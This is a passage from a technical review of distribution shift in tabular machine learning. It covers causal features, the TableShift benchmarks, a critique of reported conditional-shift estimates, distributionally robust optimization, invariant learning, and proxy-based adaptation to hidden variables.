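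The guarantee can be irrelevant because a direct cause is missing from the data, as in the missing-variable view, or because the relationship between causes and outcome has changed, as in the rival view. It can also be irrelevant when every assumption is true but the shift is mild, because the other columns still help. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in the target only after a strong shift. Similarly, a model would do better without the nurse's box only if the box's agreement with the laboratory in the target fell below 50%.

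Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in this kind of data, but their experiments don't identify which one fails. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply to them, argues that the conflict is only apparent and that restricting a model to causal features is a naive reading of causal theory. It supports this argument using Nastl and Hardt's own plots of conditional shift for each feature.

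Consequences probably work well as features partly because of how the benchmark's data was collected. The environments in a task usually come from a single survey or database, so everyone answered the same questions or had their records kept in much the same way. A high blood pressure reading therefore means nearly the same thing in source and target. The box failed because two hospitals used it differently, and data from a single questionnaire rarely contains a difference like that. Consequences will probably cause more trouble when developers combine records from separate institutions than they did in these 16 tasks.

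### Removing a column is not the same as collecting one

Hiding columns repeats, on a larger scale, what Cai and colleagues did when they withheld education. It can show that a recorded variable matters and that its relationship to the outcome carries over to the new distribution. But it can only test variables that somebody already thought worth including in the survey. Any loss that remains once the model has every column is due to something else, which this experiment can't identify.

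Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to conditional shift, even when it rises in both places and the gap between them shrinks. In the first section's example of the retirement county and the commuter county, we can change the share of the younger group with degrees to 30% in both. Employment then depends on age in the same way in each county, and only the age mix differs.

| Model | Error in source | Error in target | Loss |
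|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| Age and degree | 10.5% | 21.5% | 11 points |

Adding the degree improves accuracy in both counties and removes almost half of the loss, which is the pattern Nastl and Hardt found. But there was no conditional shift to begin with. The target has more people whose employment is hard to predict, and the degree makes them easier to predict. Researchers would have to measure the conditional shift to find out whether the added columns shrank it.

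### Eight tasks with the loss in figures

Reddy and colleagues attempted that measurement on eight of the TableShift tasks, using Nastl and Hardt's grouping of the columns. Their accuracies show how much of the gain is specific to the target. The figures below are averages over the eight tasks and over five randomly chosen settings for each method. They appear in the May 2025 preprint, and Abbavaram and colleagues repeat them on their 2026 conference slides.

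| Features | Boosted trees: source | Target | Loss | Neural network: source | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.24% | 69.92% | 11.32 | 80.51% | 69.70% | 10.81 |
| Arguably causal | 84.84% | 76.72% | 8.12 | 81.93% | 73.84% | 8.09 |
| All | 85.22% | 77.00% | 8.22 | 83.64% | 73.29% | 10.35 |

Adding arguably causal features to the causal ones raised the boosted trees' accuracy by 6.8 points in the target. It also raised accuracy in the source by 3.6 points, so part of the gain came from the added features being good predictors. The other 3.2 points are the reduction in the accuracy drop from source to target, and only this part could reflect a smaller conditional shift.

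The remaining columns barely improved the trees' accuracy. They lowered the neural network's accuracy in the target by half a point while raising its accuracy in the source by 1.7 points. Nastl and Hardt found no such reversal, but they tuned each method and kept the best model, whereas Reddy and colleagues averaged over random settings. A developer who picks one method and tunes it lightly could well see accuracy rise in the source and fall in the target, as it did for the network.

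The number of points lost differs greatly between tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tuned the neural network on five of the eight tasks, where it lost only 2.8 points on average. If untuned networks lose a similar amount on those five, the other three tasks (hypertension, public health insurance coverage and the ASSISTments learning data) must lose about 20 points on average for the overall average to be 10.35.

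### Losses that follow the outcome's frequency

Reddy and colleagues estimate that those three tasks also have the largest changes in how common the outcome is. This agrees with TableShift, where Gardner, Popović and Schmidt found that models tend to lose more accuracy between source and target when the outcome's frequency has changed more. They also found that models that are more accurate in the source tend to be more accurate in the target. Reddy and colleagues' averages show the same pattern, with their five methods ranking in the same order in source and target when all the features are used.

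When the most common answer becomes less frequent, the accuracy of a model that always gives that answer falls by exactly the same amount. Reddy and colleagues' results appear to include such a model. One of their tuned methods, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a single classifier that is best in every source environment at once. On three tasks, IRM's accuracy was identical to two decimal places under all five random seeds, as it would be if the model gave everyone the same answer.

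| Task | Constant answer: source | Target | Loss | Neural network: source | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 80.91% | 78.01% | 2.90 | 84.74% | 82.00% | 2.74 |
| Unemployment | 96.61% | 94.84% | 1.77 | 97.27% | 96.04% | 1.23 |
| Income | 67.91% | 60.20% | 7.71 | 82.92% | 81.46% | 1.46 |

On the food stamps task, the network loses about as much as a model that ignores the features. On the income task, it loses far less. The share of high earners rises from 32% to 40%, but the network's features seem to account for most of this, so little of it looks like a conditional shift. The target presumably has more people with the education and occupations that pay well.

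A missing variable and a new rule can each change how often the outcome occurs, so such a change does not favour either explanation of conditional shift. Predictions can also be unstable when the outcome's frequency is stable, as in the earlier example of the swapped exam results.

### Checking the measured conditional shift

Seven of Reddy and colleagues' eight estimates of conditional shift are close to two bits, above the one-bit limit for a yes-or-no outcome. The limit for unemployment is much lower. If about 3% of people are unemployed in the source and 5% in the target, the total uncertainty about the outcome, which limits the shift, is roughly a quarter of a bit. The reported conditional shift is 2.010 bits.

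The other columns of their results allow a second estimate. By the chain rule,

I(Y;E|X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E)

and Reddy and colleagues report all three terms on the right. The first is the change in the outcome's frequency, the second the change in the features among cases with the same outcome, and the third the covariate shift.

| Task | Outcome shift, I(Y;E) | Conditional shift, reported | Conditional shift, from the chain rule |
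|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 0.068 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.030 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.075 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public coverage | 0.412 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.019 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 0.048 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.183 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments | 0.260 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The reported values are too large by amounts that vary enough to change the order of the tasks. Among the first seven tasks, public coverage and hypertension have the largest conditional shifts when computed by the chain rule but the smallest reported ones. A reader who used the reported values to find where outcomes had changed most would pick the wrong tasks.

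The estimator is a likely source of the error. Reddy and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method from the npeet software package, according to the instructions published with their code. The method was designed for continuous measurements, where mutual information has no upper limit, so it can return more than one bit if the software treats a yes-or-no column as a continuous number. The instructions and the conference slides include no comment on the values, though an appendix to the preprint gives one bit as the maximum for two-valued variables.

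The researchers also repeated the estimate on ten random subsets of 40,000 cases to test whether each measure differs from zero, and took the result as a sign of hidden confounding shifts in real data. The test shows that the estimates vary little between subsets, but an estimator that wrongly returned two bits for a dataset with no shift would also pass.

The chain-rule figures are possible values, but they also deserve little trust. If 19% of cases in the source and 22% in the target receive food stamps, as the constant answer suggests, knowing whether a case is from the source or the target gives about 0.001 bits of information about the outcome. The reported outcome shift is 30 times larger. That figure could be right only if the environment variable also separates the source regions from one another and food-stamp receipt varies a good deal among them.

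The values in the last column are also suspiciously close to the outcome shift in almost every task, and Reddy and colleagues note the same near-equality for the features that their models learn. This could mean that the recorded features account for almost none of the difference in outcomes between environments, which would be strong evidence for missing variables or changed rules. But an estimator that extracts little information from a large set of features would produce the same near-equality even if those features accounted for much of the difference. The second explanation is more plausible for income, where the network's features evidently do account for much of the difference.

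One of their theoretical results also relies on the near-equality. They show that if a hidden confounder affects both features and outcome, and causation between features and outcome runs in only one direction, the information in a prediction equals the information its features carry within environments, minus whatever the prediction fails to use. They conclude that a model should learn relationships specific to each environment. By the chain rule, though, the formula is exact only when the conditional shift equals the outcome shift. It fails when a hidden variable acts on the outcome almost entirely through the recorded features, because such a variable can make the outcome much more common with hardly any conditional shift.

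The supporting evidence is that methods with a higher value of this quantity are more accurate. But accurate predictions carry more information about the outcome, so one would expect this correlation even without a hidden confounder.

### Why boosted trees cope better

Boosted trees were 3.7 points more accurate than the neural network in the target with all features, but only 1.6 points more accurate in the source. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Reddy, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that boosting succeeds because it can infer environments from the data and predict well within each one. Other researchers had attributed its success to lower variance, selection of useful features and the way it handles missing variables.

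In the drug example, a straight line through all the patients slopes the wrong way. But if doses vary little within each hospital, a tree can separate the three hospitals by splitting between their average doses, even though no column names the hospital. Further splits can then pick up the rise in score with dose within each hospital. The dose serves as a proxy for how ill the patients are.

But the tree has learned which hospital patients with a given dose usually attend, and this doesn't help when dose no longer indicates the hospital. If a doctor in the first hospital raises a patient's dose to the second hospital's average, the tree treats the patient as one of the second hospital's and wrongly predicts a lower score, just as the straight line does.

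On the slides for *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, the team defines a predictor as *α-predictively sufficient* if, among cases with the same prediction, its errors carry at most α bits of information about the environment. When α is zero, a predicted 60% chance is equally trustworthy, or equally wrong, in every environment. The team proves that boosting reaches this state within a limited number of rounds, each of which adds one small model. They assume that every round adds at least γ bits of new information about the outcome. The limit is

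T = (H(Y) − α − I(Y;Ŷ₀)) / (pγ)

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, Ŷ₀ is the starting prediction and p is a further constant.

The formula shows that the assumption is demanding. If each round keeps contributing until T, the predictions account for all but α bits of the uncertainty about the outcome. The errors then can't carry more than α bits of information about anything, including the environment. So the guarantee applies when the features almost completely determine the outcome, which is not the case when a missing variable matters.

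In the degree example, everyone has the same features, so no tree can split the group and no boosting round adds information. The errors contain 0.0294 bits of information about the environment under every algorithm. Boosting can make better use of any information the recorded columns contain about a hidden variable, but here they contain none.

It is not known whether this mechanism produced the trees' lead on the eight tasks. The real-data scripts in gautam0707's published code, *Boosting_for_predictive_sufficiency*, use California house prices and newsgroup posts. One could test the mechanism directly on TableShift by measuring how closely the groups that the trees form match the actual environments, and whether the trees' advantage over a neural network grows with the match.

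### Would a changed rule have looked different?

Nastl and Hardt's result counts against one version of the view that outcome rules change, in which the rules vary freely from one environment to the next. If they did, the relationships between the outcome and the additional columns would vary too, and a model that relied on those columns would sometimes do worse in the target than one without them. This never happened among tuned models in the 16 tasks. The tasks are not all independent, since four use the same census survey and two use the same hospital database, but the result would still be hard to reconcile with freely varying rules.

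A milder change in the rule can make the outcome more or less likely for everybody while leaving each column about as informative as before. In the invented example of workers in California and Puerto Rico, the rule had changed for every worker, and adding the English variable still made the model far more accurate in Puerto Rico. In such cases, the benchmarks would show better accuracy with more columns, a smaller loss, and a change in the outcome's frequency, just as they would if a hidden variable had shifted.

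The losses that remain when the model has every column, which average 8.2 points for boosted trees, are the useful cases for telling the two apart. Researchers could look outside the dataset for a variable that reduces them, as Liu and colleagues did with English proficiency. Public health insurance coverage would be a good task to start with because its loss is probably among the largest. The benchmark uses only 19 features for it, and the Census Bureau survey they come from covers much more.

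## Collecting better features compared with training for robustness

Finding a missing variable can take months, and the search may fail. Developers can instead keep the columns they have and use robust training, which trains the model to perform acceptably across a range of possible targets. This requires no new data, no guess about which variable is missing, and no knowledge of where people will use the model next. It can also limit the worst-case error, even if the outcome rule itself changes.

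The degree example, in which 45% of a group work in the source and 65% in the target, shows how useful such a limit is. Suppose the model reports a probability of employment and developers score it by squared error.

| Prediction | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 for everyone (trained on the source) | 0.2475 | 0.2675 |
| 0.50 for everyone (best in the worst case) | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
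| 0.65 for everyone (retrained on the target) | 0.2875 | 0.2275 |
| 0.80 with a degree, 0.30 without | 0.1950 | 0.1750 |

Predicting 0.5 for everyone raises the error by 0.0025 in the source and lowers it by 0.0175 in the target. The error is 0.25 whatever share of the group works, so this limit on the error also holds if the outcome rule changes. But the prediction doesn't help identify which people are likely to have a job.

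Adding the degree variable removes the cause of the shift here, whereas robust training limits the damage. As long as the employment rates for graduates and for everyone else stay the same, the error of the model with the degree variable can't exceed 0.21, whatever the mix of the two groups. If the rates changed to 30% for graduates and 80% for everyone else, the same model's error would be 0.425 in a population with the source's share of degrees. If both original rates rose by 20 points instead, its error would be 0.215, still lower than the robust model's 0.25.

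### How distributionally robust optimization works

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the source data, whereas distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimises the largest average error across a collection of populations, called the *uncertainty set* or *ambiguity set*.

1. The developers choose a number k. The uncertainty set then contains every population in which no kind of case, meaning a combination of features and outcome, is more than k times as common as in the source.
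2. The algorithm finds the population in the set on which the current model does worst. To do this, it gives the cases with the largest errors up to k times their normal weight and takes that weight away from the rest.
3. It adjusts the model to reduce the error on that population.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model stops changing.

Suppose k is 1.5 and the model starts by predicting 0.45 for everyone in the degree example. The squared error is 0.3025 for people who work and 0.2025 for people who don't, so the worst population has as many workers as the set allows, 67.5%. The algorithm raises the prediction to reduce the error on them. At 0.5 both errors are 0.25, so reweighting no longer changes the average, and the algorithm stops.

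With k at 1.05, the largest possible share of workers is 47.25%, and the algorithm stops at a prediction of 0.4725. The error on the target is 0.259, only slightly lower than with ordinary training, because the real target lies outside the set.

DRO does not require measuring the hidden variable, but its guarantee depends on how far that variable shifts. If the outcome depends on the features and hidden variable in the same way in the source and the target, and no combination of features and hidden value is more than k times as common in the target, then no combination of features and outcome is either. The target is then inside the set of distributions that DRO guards against. When the share of the group with degrees rises from 30% to 70%, k = 7/3 is enough. DRO of this kind also needs overlap, because the guarantee fails if the target contains a hidden value that never occurs in the source,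 such as an unfamiliar income limit for food stamps.

The set for k = 7/3 is also much wider than necessary. It includes populations in which everybody works and populations in which nobody does, whereas a change of that size in the share of people with degrees would keep employment between 30% and 65%. DRO has to allow for the extra populations because it isn't given any information about how degrees affect employment.

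Some versions of DRO reweight only the features and hold the distribution of outcomes given the features fixed. They cannot help in the degree example because everyone in the group has the same features. The uncertainty set therefore contains only the source distribution, and the method returns 0.45. *Group DRO* minimises the error on whichever recorded group has the highest error, with groups defined by, for example, sex or source state. If the source states had employment rates of 40% and 45%, it would not prepare the model for a target with a rate of 65%.

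DRO works best when developers can describe the likely shift in a few words. Namkoong gives the example of an auto-complete service that is less accurate for a minority of its users. If those users leave, the next round of training data contains even fewer of them, and the service gets worse for those who remain. In his work with Hashimoto, Srivastava and Liang, DRO counteracted this effect without information on which users belonged to the minority.

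### How invariant learning works

Invariant learning trains on several source environments and aims to keep only what works in all of them. In invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the best-known version, one part of the model turns the features into a summary and another predicts from that summary. Training minimises the ordinary error plus a penalty. The penalty is large if a small adjustment to the predicting part would reduce the error in some environment, and zero when the same predictor is optimal in every environment.

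In the earlier example with the swapped exam results, 55% of high scorers and 35% of low scorers have jobs in one place, and the percentages are reversed in the other. A method trained on labelled data from two places like these can learn to ignore the exam.

| Model | Error in first place | Error in second place |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the exam, trained on the first place | 0.2375 | 0.2775 |
| Ignores the exam, predicts 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
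| Uses the degree | 0.1950 | 0.1950 |

Invariant learning keeps an unreliable feature from harming predictions, as it would with the nurse's box if the training data included hospitals with both conventions. It can't supply the missing information that made the feature unreliable. It also assumes that some summary of the recorded features has the same relationship to the outcome everywhere, so the hidden causes must not shift among people with the same summary. The single-group degree example has no such summary, because the correct prediction is 0.45 in one place and 0.65 in the other.

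IRM also depends on which environments are in the training data. If the exam result meant the same thing in every source state, IRM would keep it and fail in a target state where the meaning was reversed. Liu and colleagues add that many datasets have no environment labels, and that meaningful ones are hard to create afterwards. They also cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that carefully tuned ordinary training beat the best specialised methods on average.

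### What the benchmarks found

In their 2023 benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. The methods included ordinary models such as logistic regression, neural networks and tree ensembles, as well as five kinds of DRO, six methods that rebalance the training data, and several that enforce fairness between groups. They picked the best of each method's 200 settings using only source data.

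No family of methods was consistently more robust than the others. DRO was competitive in three of the seven settings and fell behind in the rest, and its accuracy varied widely with its configuration. The rebalancing and fairness methods did about as well as XGBoost, the tree method they were built on. Tree ensembles were competitive in six settings, but they lost as much accuracy between source and target as other methods. Their advantage in the target may reflect a better fit to the source.

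The ranking of ordinary methods also changed from one shift to the next. In a task of predicting who had recently changed address, XGBoost fell from 80.0% in Mississippi to 71.2% in Hawaii, while logistic regression stayed at 76.9%. In Puerto Rico, the six ordinary methods trained on California scored between 67.0% and 73.2%, with logistic regression the best and 1.5 points ahead of XGBoost. Adding English proficiency as a feature improved XGBoost there by about eight points, several times the gain from switching to the best ordinary algorithm.

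The team built its DRO methods on neural networks because DRO is difficult to combine with decision trees. This makes the comparison with XGBoost hard to interpret, since a performance gap could come from the network rather than the robust objective.

Namkoong describes later work by the same team, which analyzed how the accuracy of 10,000 DRO models relates to the type of model, the shape and size of the uncertainty set, the method of choosing settings and the type of shift. The type of model mattered most, with trees well ahead, and the effect of the uncertainty set varied by outcome. DRO was unreliable even when the team judged it by its performance in the worst state, a measure closer to what DRO is designed for.

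In the August 2025 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues compared 45 methods in 90,000 configurations across eight datasets and 172 source-target pairs. Robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones, and model class and tuning affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its size did.

Namkoong's slides also suggest why. The team extracted the worst-case population that a DRO model was optimized for in California and compared it with real states. Outcomes in that population were harder to predict than in any realistic target, and the DRO model's accuracy was low even in California. When the team trained tree ensembles on the worst-case population for the public health insurance task, accuracy improved in the worst of 50 states but dropped a lot across the states as a whole. Most developers would not accept that tradeoff, though one who cares only about the worst state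 might.

### Whether the uncertainty sets were badly chosen

A defender of DRO could argue that these results count against particular uncertainty sets, not DRO itself. Most sets contain every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution, and Namkoong says that researchers choose them mainly for convenience. A set that matched the changes likely to occur might do much better.

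The most favourable evidence for robust training comes from *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a commentary in an information systems journal. The method it describes uses an uncertainty set that explicitly covers conditional shift. During training, the algorithm alters real records to create fictitious ones that the current model gets wrong. It favours fictitious records that stay close to the original and that a model trained on a different source environment gets right, because these are cases where the source environments differ. The model then trains on the real and fictitious records together.

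The first test of the method used data on customers of a US online shop. The shop had trained a model on people who first bought in early and mid 2012, to predict who would not buy again within a year. In October 2012 it launched its first "buy one, get two free" offer. Its earlier discounts had never exceeded 20%. Customers who received large discounts by email were more likely to leave before the campaign, but less likely to leave after it. The second test was to predict deaths in intensive care, with training data from three regions of the United States and test data from the fourth.

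The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Customers leaving | Deaths in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.659 | 0.852 |
| IRM | 0.662 | 0.881 |
| Group DRO | 0.670 | 0.868 |
| Best other robust method | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| DRO with conditional shift in the set | 0.689 | 0.914 |

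The new method beat ordinary training in every month and every region, which is good evidence that the design of the uncertainty set matters but weaker evidence that robust training is the best remedy. The comparison included only neural networks, and changing the model class might have produced roughly a third of the same gain. In a separate test on the shop's customers after the campaign, ordinary XGBoost scored 0.686 and an ordinary network 0.676. The researchers also designed the winning method, and they did not test adding any variables, although the intensive-care model had only 13 clinical features. The new method's score of 0.689 was still below the 0.729 that an ordinary network scored before the campaign.

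They acknowledge that the method can fail, as ordinary training can, if the real shift goes beyond the differences among the source environments. They also argue that benchmarks such as the 15-task one in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* mostly test covariate shift. That criticism doesn't apply to Liu and colleagues, who chose several settings because conditional shift dominated them.

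Namkoong's team also tried to improve the uncertainty sets. For an income model trained on people under 25 and used on older people, they let DRO vary only the features that differ most between age groups. For a model of public health insurance trained on data from Nebraska and used in Louisiana, they found that income's relationship with the outcome had changed most, and built the set around income. In both cases, accuracy depended heavily on which variables they allowed to shift. A well-chosen set can therefore help, but choosing it for Louisiana required outcomes from Louisiana. That removes DRO's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need a known target, and a developer with those outcomes has other ways to use them.

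### Using a few records from the target

Liu and colleagues trained five ordinary methods on data from 20,000 Californians, then added 250 Puerto Rican workers to the training data. They drew the 250 either at random from all Puerto Rican workers or from the group their search had identified as affected, mainly college-educated women in professional jobs. Adding workers from the affected group raised accuracy in Puerto Rico more. They repeated the comparison with 100, 200 and 300 records and again found a steady gain from the targeted ones.

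Developers need fewer target records if they collect them only from the group with a conditional shift. Suppose the source data contain 1,000 people from the degree group, 450 of them employed, and the developers add target records from that group, 65% of which are of employed people. The majority in the pooled data changes to "employed" once they add more than 333 records. If they instead spread the records evenly over four groups, and only the degree group has a conditional shift, they need more than 1,333 in total before the prediction for that group changes.

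As with retraining in the degree example, the new prediction is better in the target and worse in the source. Developers with enough target records can avoid the worse source predictions by training a separate model for the target.

The labelling needed is also more than the 250 records, because the search that identifies the affected group needs labelled target records of its own. The team had 4,000 records from its target places. With small samples, the tree methods XGBoost and LightGBM fitted the noise in the target data, so the researchers used a random forest for the search.

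Target records can also be used for tuning. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings in four ways. Three used only source data: the best average accuracy, the smallest gap between subgroups, and the best accuracy in the worst subgroup. Results hardly differed among these three. Choosing settings by accuracy on Puerto Rican data clearly improved DRO and tree ensembles but helped the rebalancing methods little.

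Tuning needs fewer labels than training because the labels are used only to rank models that already exist. But with 250 labeled records, an estimated accuracy of about 75% has a standard error of 2.7 points. That is precise enough to detect a setting ten points worse than another, but not to choose the best of 200 similar ones.

### What a new feature costs

The English variable was almost free, but usually someone has to collect a new variable for every training case and every case the model scores. Suppose a question costs $1 per person and a labelled target record costs $20. Asking 20,000 people in the training data costs $20,000, the same as 250 labelled records in each of four targets, and asking everyone the model scores costs extra. Collecting a feature that transfers becomes a better investment as the model is used in more places.

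Some information is also sensitive, and people may not want to tell a lender about their health or how well they speak English. In the United States, where lenders may not discriminate by national origin, asking about English comes close to asking about national origin. The alternative also has privacy problems. Liu and colleagues warn that collecting extra records from a badly served group may raise ethical concerns when the group is marginalised, and that misuse of the search for such groups could harm vulnerable people.

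New features often can't be added to past records. A person's degree is easy to ask about later, but nobody can recover how ill a patient felt on admission five years ago. The online shop used data from a customer's first 30 days and waited a year to find out whether the person bought again. If it had started recording a new feature in February 2014, it would have had no customers with both that feature and a known outcome until February 2015. It could have retrained with DRO on its existing data the same day.

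Even a variable that developers have collected can have wrong values when the model is used. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies US government records, which are more complete for people who rely on public services. The records include doctor visits that Medicaid pays for. A privately insured person with the same number of visits may have a recorded count of zero, which looks the same as a true zero.

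A mathematical analysis of linear models shows that missing entries in a feature pull its weight towards zero and shift weight to correlated features. Experiments on real datasets then deleted entries from one group at a time. In census data on income, replacing some of a group's education or working-hours values with zero put fewer of its members among the model's top predictions, and the effect grew as more values were replaced.

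The usual repairs did not work reliably. Dropping the incomplete feature created its own disparity. Without working hours, for example, the model selected too many women and too few men, because the women in the data worked fewer hours on average. Replacing zeros with estimates also overwrote the zeros that were correct. Training only on complete rows recovered the right weights, but the predictions were still wrong for people whose records had gaps. The study's corrections had some success, but they depend on an estimate of how much data is missing.

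Under-reporting can cancel the advantage of a new variable. In the degree example, suppose the source records every degree but the target lists a share m of graduates as having none. The model predicts 0.3 for these graduates, and its error on them rises from 0.16 to 0.41. Graduates are 70% of the target, so the total error is 0.175 + 0.175m. If more than about 43% of degrees are missing, the model does worse than predicting 0.5 for everyone. Above about 53%, it does worse than the original model without the variable.

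### An order of steps

Cai and colleagues point out that a diagnosis is most useful when some remedies cost much more than others. Developers who can get labelled records from the target could try remedies in order, from cheapest to most expensive.

1. Tune several ordinary models, including tree ensembles, and use the target records to choose among them. Compare the winner with a rule that gives everyone the most common answer.
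2. Decompose the remaining loss. If covariate shift causes it, reweight or extend the training data and don't look for new variables.
3. If conditional shift causes it, search for the most affected group and ask people who know the target what is different about that group. They may say that a law or a price has changed, which developers can sometimes write into a feature directly, as with the food-stamp limits.
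4. Name one candidate variable and check whether an existing survey or database already contains it for the same people.
5. Run a pilot before paying for full collection. Record the variable for some cases in both places and count how often it is missing in each. The pilot should show that outcomes among people with the same features, including the new one, are closer than before. The retrained model should also be more accurate in the target, which a smaller shift does not guarantee.
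6. If the pilot succeeds, collect the variable for training and for use. If it fails, spend the money on labelled records from the affected group and train a separate model for the target.

Collecting a new variable is the best choice when it varies in the source, people record it reliably in both the source and the targets, and the model has to serve several targets. Collecting more target labels is better when the rule that determines the outcome has changed, when the variable is too private or too slow to collect, or when there is only one target and it will stay stable for a while.

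Robust training is the best choice when developers can't get target data, for example because the market or attack doesn't exist yet. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* recommends listing the likely changes first and matching the method to them. Developers can then hold out each source environment in turn to set the size of the uncertainty set, and test the model on increasingly strong simulated shifts to find where it fails. The commentary suggests measuring a shift's strength by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If its error rate is ε, the distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is zero when the classifier can only guess. In the degree example, this distance is zero if the classifier sees only the features, so developers who simulate a conditional shift have to change the outcomes and include them in the measurement.

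The commentary compares robust training to an insurance policy. In the degree example, the premium is the 0.0025 increase in loss from predicting 0.5 instead of 0.45 if the next population resembles the source. If it resembles the target, the same change lowers the loss by 0.0175. Predicting 0.5 therefore reduces the average loss if the chance of meeting a population like the target is above one in eight. For developers who care more about the worst case than the average, it can be worthwhile at lower odds.

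## What can be done when the variable cannot be measured

Robust training limits the damage from a hidden variable without using any information about it. But developers who can't measure the variable often have some information about it, such as a proxy, data from several places, written facts about those places, or a column that records the variable only part of the time. With enough assumptions, they can use this information to work out how outcomes have changed in the target, even if they have few or no outcomes from there.

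### Estimating the shift from a proxy

In the degree example, 30% of the source group and 70% of the target group have degrees, but nobody recorded who has one. Suppose there is also a second source group, where 10% have degrees, and the records show who belongs to a library. In every group, 60% of graduates and 20% of other people are members, and membership doesn't affect anyone's chance of a job. The developers don't know any of these percentages. They have library and employment records from both sources, but only library records from the target.

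| Place | Library members | Employed |
|---|---|---|
| First source | 32% | 45% |
| Second source | 24% | 35% |
| Target | 48% | unknown |

Membership is 8 points higher in the first source than in the second, and employment is 10 points higher. Extending a line through the two sources to the target's 48% membership gives an employment rate of 65%, which matches the actual rate. The developers can now predict "employed" for everyone in the target and be right 65% of the time. A model trained on the first source with membership as an added feature would have been right 58% of the time, because it predicts "not employed" for non-members, 39% of whom have jobs in the first source but 57% in the target.

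The line amounts to a score of 1.30 for each member and 0.05 for each non-member. These are not probabilities, but they average 0.80 among graduates and 0.30 among everyone else, so they give the right employment rate for any mix of the two. Statisticians call such a score a *bridge function*. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, use bridge functions for prediction in a new place, in three steps:

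1. In each source, learn how the proxy depends on the features, for example what share of people of each age belong to a library.
2. Find one score, based on the proxy and the features, whose average matches the outcomes in every source at once.
3. Learn how the proxy depends on the features in the target, which requires no outcomes, and average the same score there.

The method assumes that the hidden variable accounts for every difference between places. Among people with the same hidden value, the features, proxy and outcomes must have the same joint distribution everywhere. Every hidden value that occurs in the target must also occur in the sources, and the proxy must be informative enough. If the hidden variable has five values, the proxy needs at least five categories and the developers need at least five sufficiently different sources. Tsai and colleagues show that if the hidden variable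 is continuous, no finite number of sources is enough in general.

Suppose the target has few libraries, so only 40% of graduates and 10% of others join one. Membership is then 31%, and the line gives an employment rate of 44% when the true rate is 65%. The developers could not detect this mistake from the target's records. They can partly test the assumptions on a third source with known outcomes, since its point should fall on the line through the other two sources' points. But even if twenty sources fell on one line, the target might not.

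### Recovering the hidden groups

The method in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) needs only one source and no proxy from the target. However, the source must also record a *concept*, an intermediate variable through which the features affect the outcome, such as a doctor's summary of a patient's test results.

1. Among source cases with the same concept value, count how often each feature value occurs with each proxy value. Repeat the count for cases with one particular outcome. Comparing the two tables, by a matrix calculation called eigendecomposition, shows how the proxy is distributed in each hidden group.
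2. Use this to estimate the probability that a person with given features belongs to each group.
3. Compare how common each feature value is in the source and the target, and solve for how much each group has grown or shrunk.
4. Multiply each person's group probabilities by these growth factors, rescale them to add up to one, and average the groups' outcome rates.

The last step is the formula

Pₜ(Y | x) ∝ Σᵤ P(Y | x, u) · Pₛ(u | x) · Pₜ(u) / Pₛ(u)

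If the share of people with degrees rises from 30% in the source to 70% in the target, someone whose features imply a 50% chance of a degree in the source has an 84% chance in the target, and their estimated chance of a job rises from 55% to 72%. The third step works only if the hidden groups differ in their features, and in the single-group example they do not. Developers who know the hidden variable during training but not during use, as can happen with sensitive demographic data, can skip the first two steps.

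In a simulation where one hidden group grew from 10% to 90% of cases, a model trained on the source had an AUROC of 0.69 in the target. A neural-network version of the method scored 0.81, and a model trained on the target scored 0.92. Reweighting for covariate shift alone scored 0.33, worse than guessing. With a very noisy proxy, a version that followed the mathematical proof more directly did worse than no adaptation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues write that their assumptions usually cannot be tested, because nobody observes the hidden variable.

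Tsai and colleagues tried both approaches on real chest X-rays, with a shift they created by resampling. In the source, 10% of women's scans and 90% of men's showed nothing abnormal, and these percentages differed in the target. The patient's age was the proxy. With radiologists' reports as the concept, adaptation recovered much of the performance of a model trained on the target. But the outcomes also came from these reports, and the method used the target's reports, so it was given information close to the outcomes it was meant to predict. With two sources and no reports, adaptation did no better than some models trained on the sources alone. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the sources may have been too few or too similar.

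### Proxies that miss some differences

Suppose that half of the graduates in the sources studied arts and half engineering, and that 70% of the arts graduates and 90% of the engineering graduates have jobs. If both kinds of graduate join libraries at the same rate, membership cannot distinguish them. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of hidden values that the proxy cannot tell apart a *latent equivalent class*. Earlier proxy methods assume that there are none. The paper proves that the estimate for the target is still unique if the sources mix the classes in sufficiently different proportions. The library example has two classes, graduates and everyone else, so its two sources are enough.

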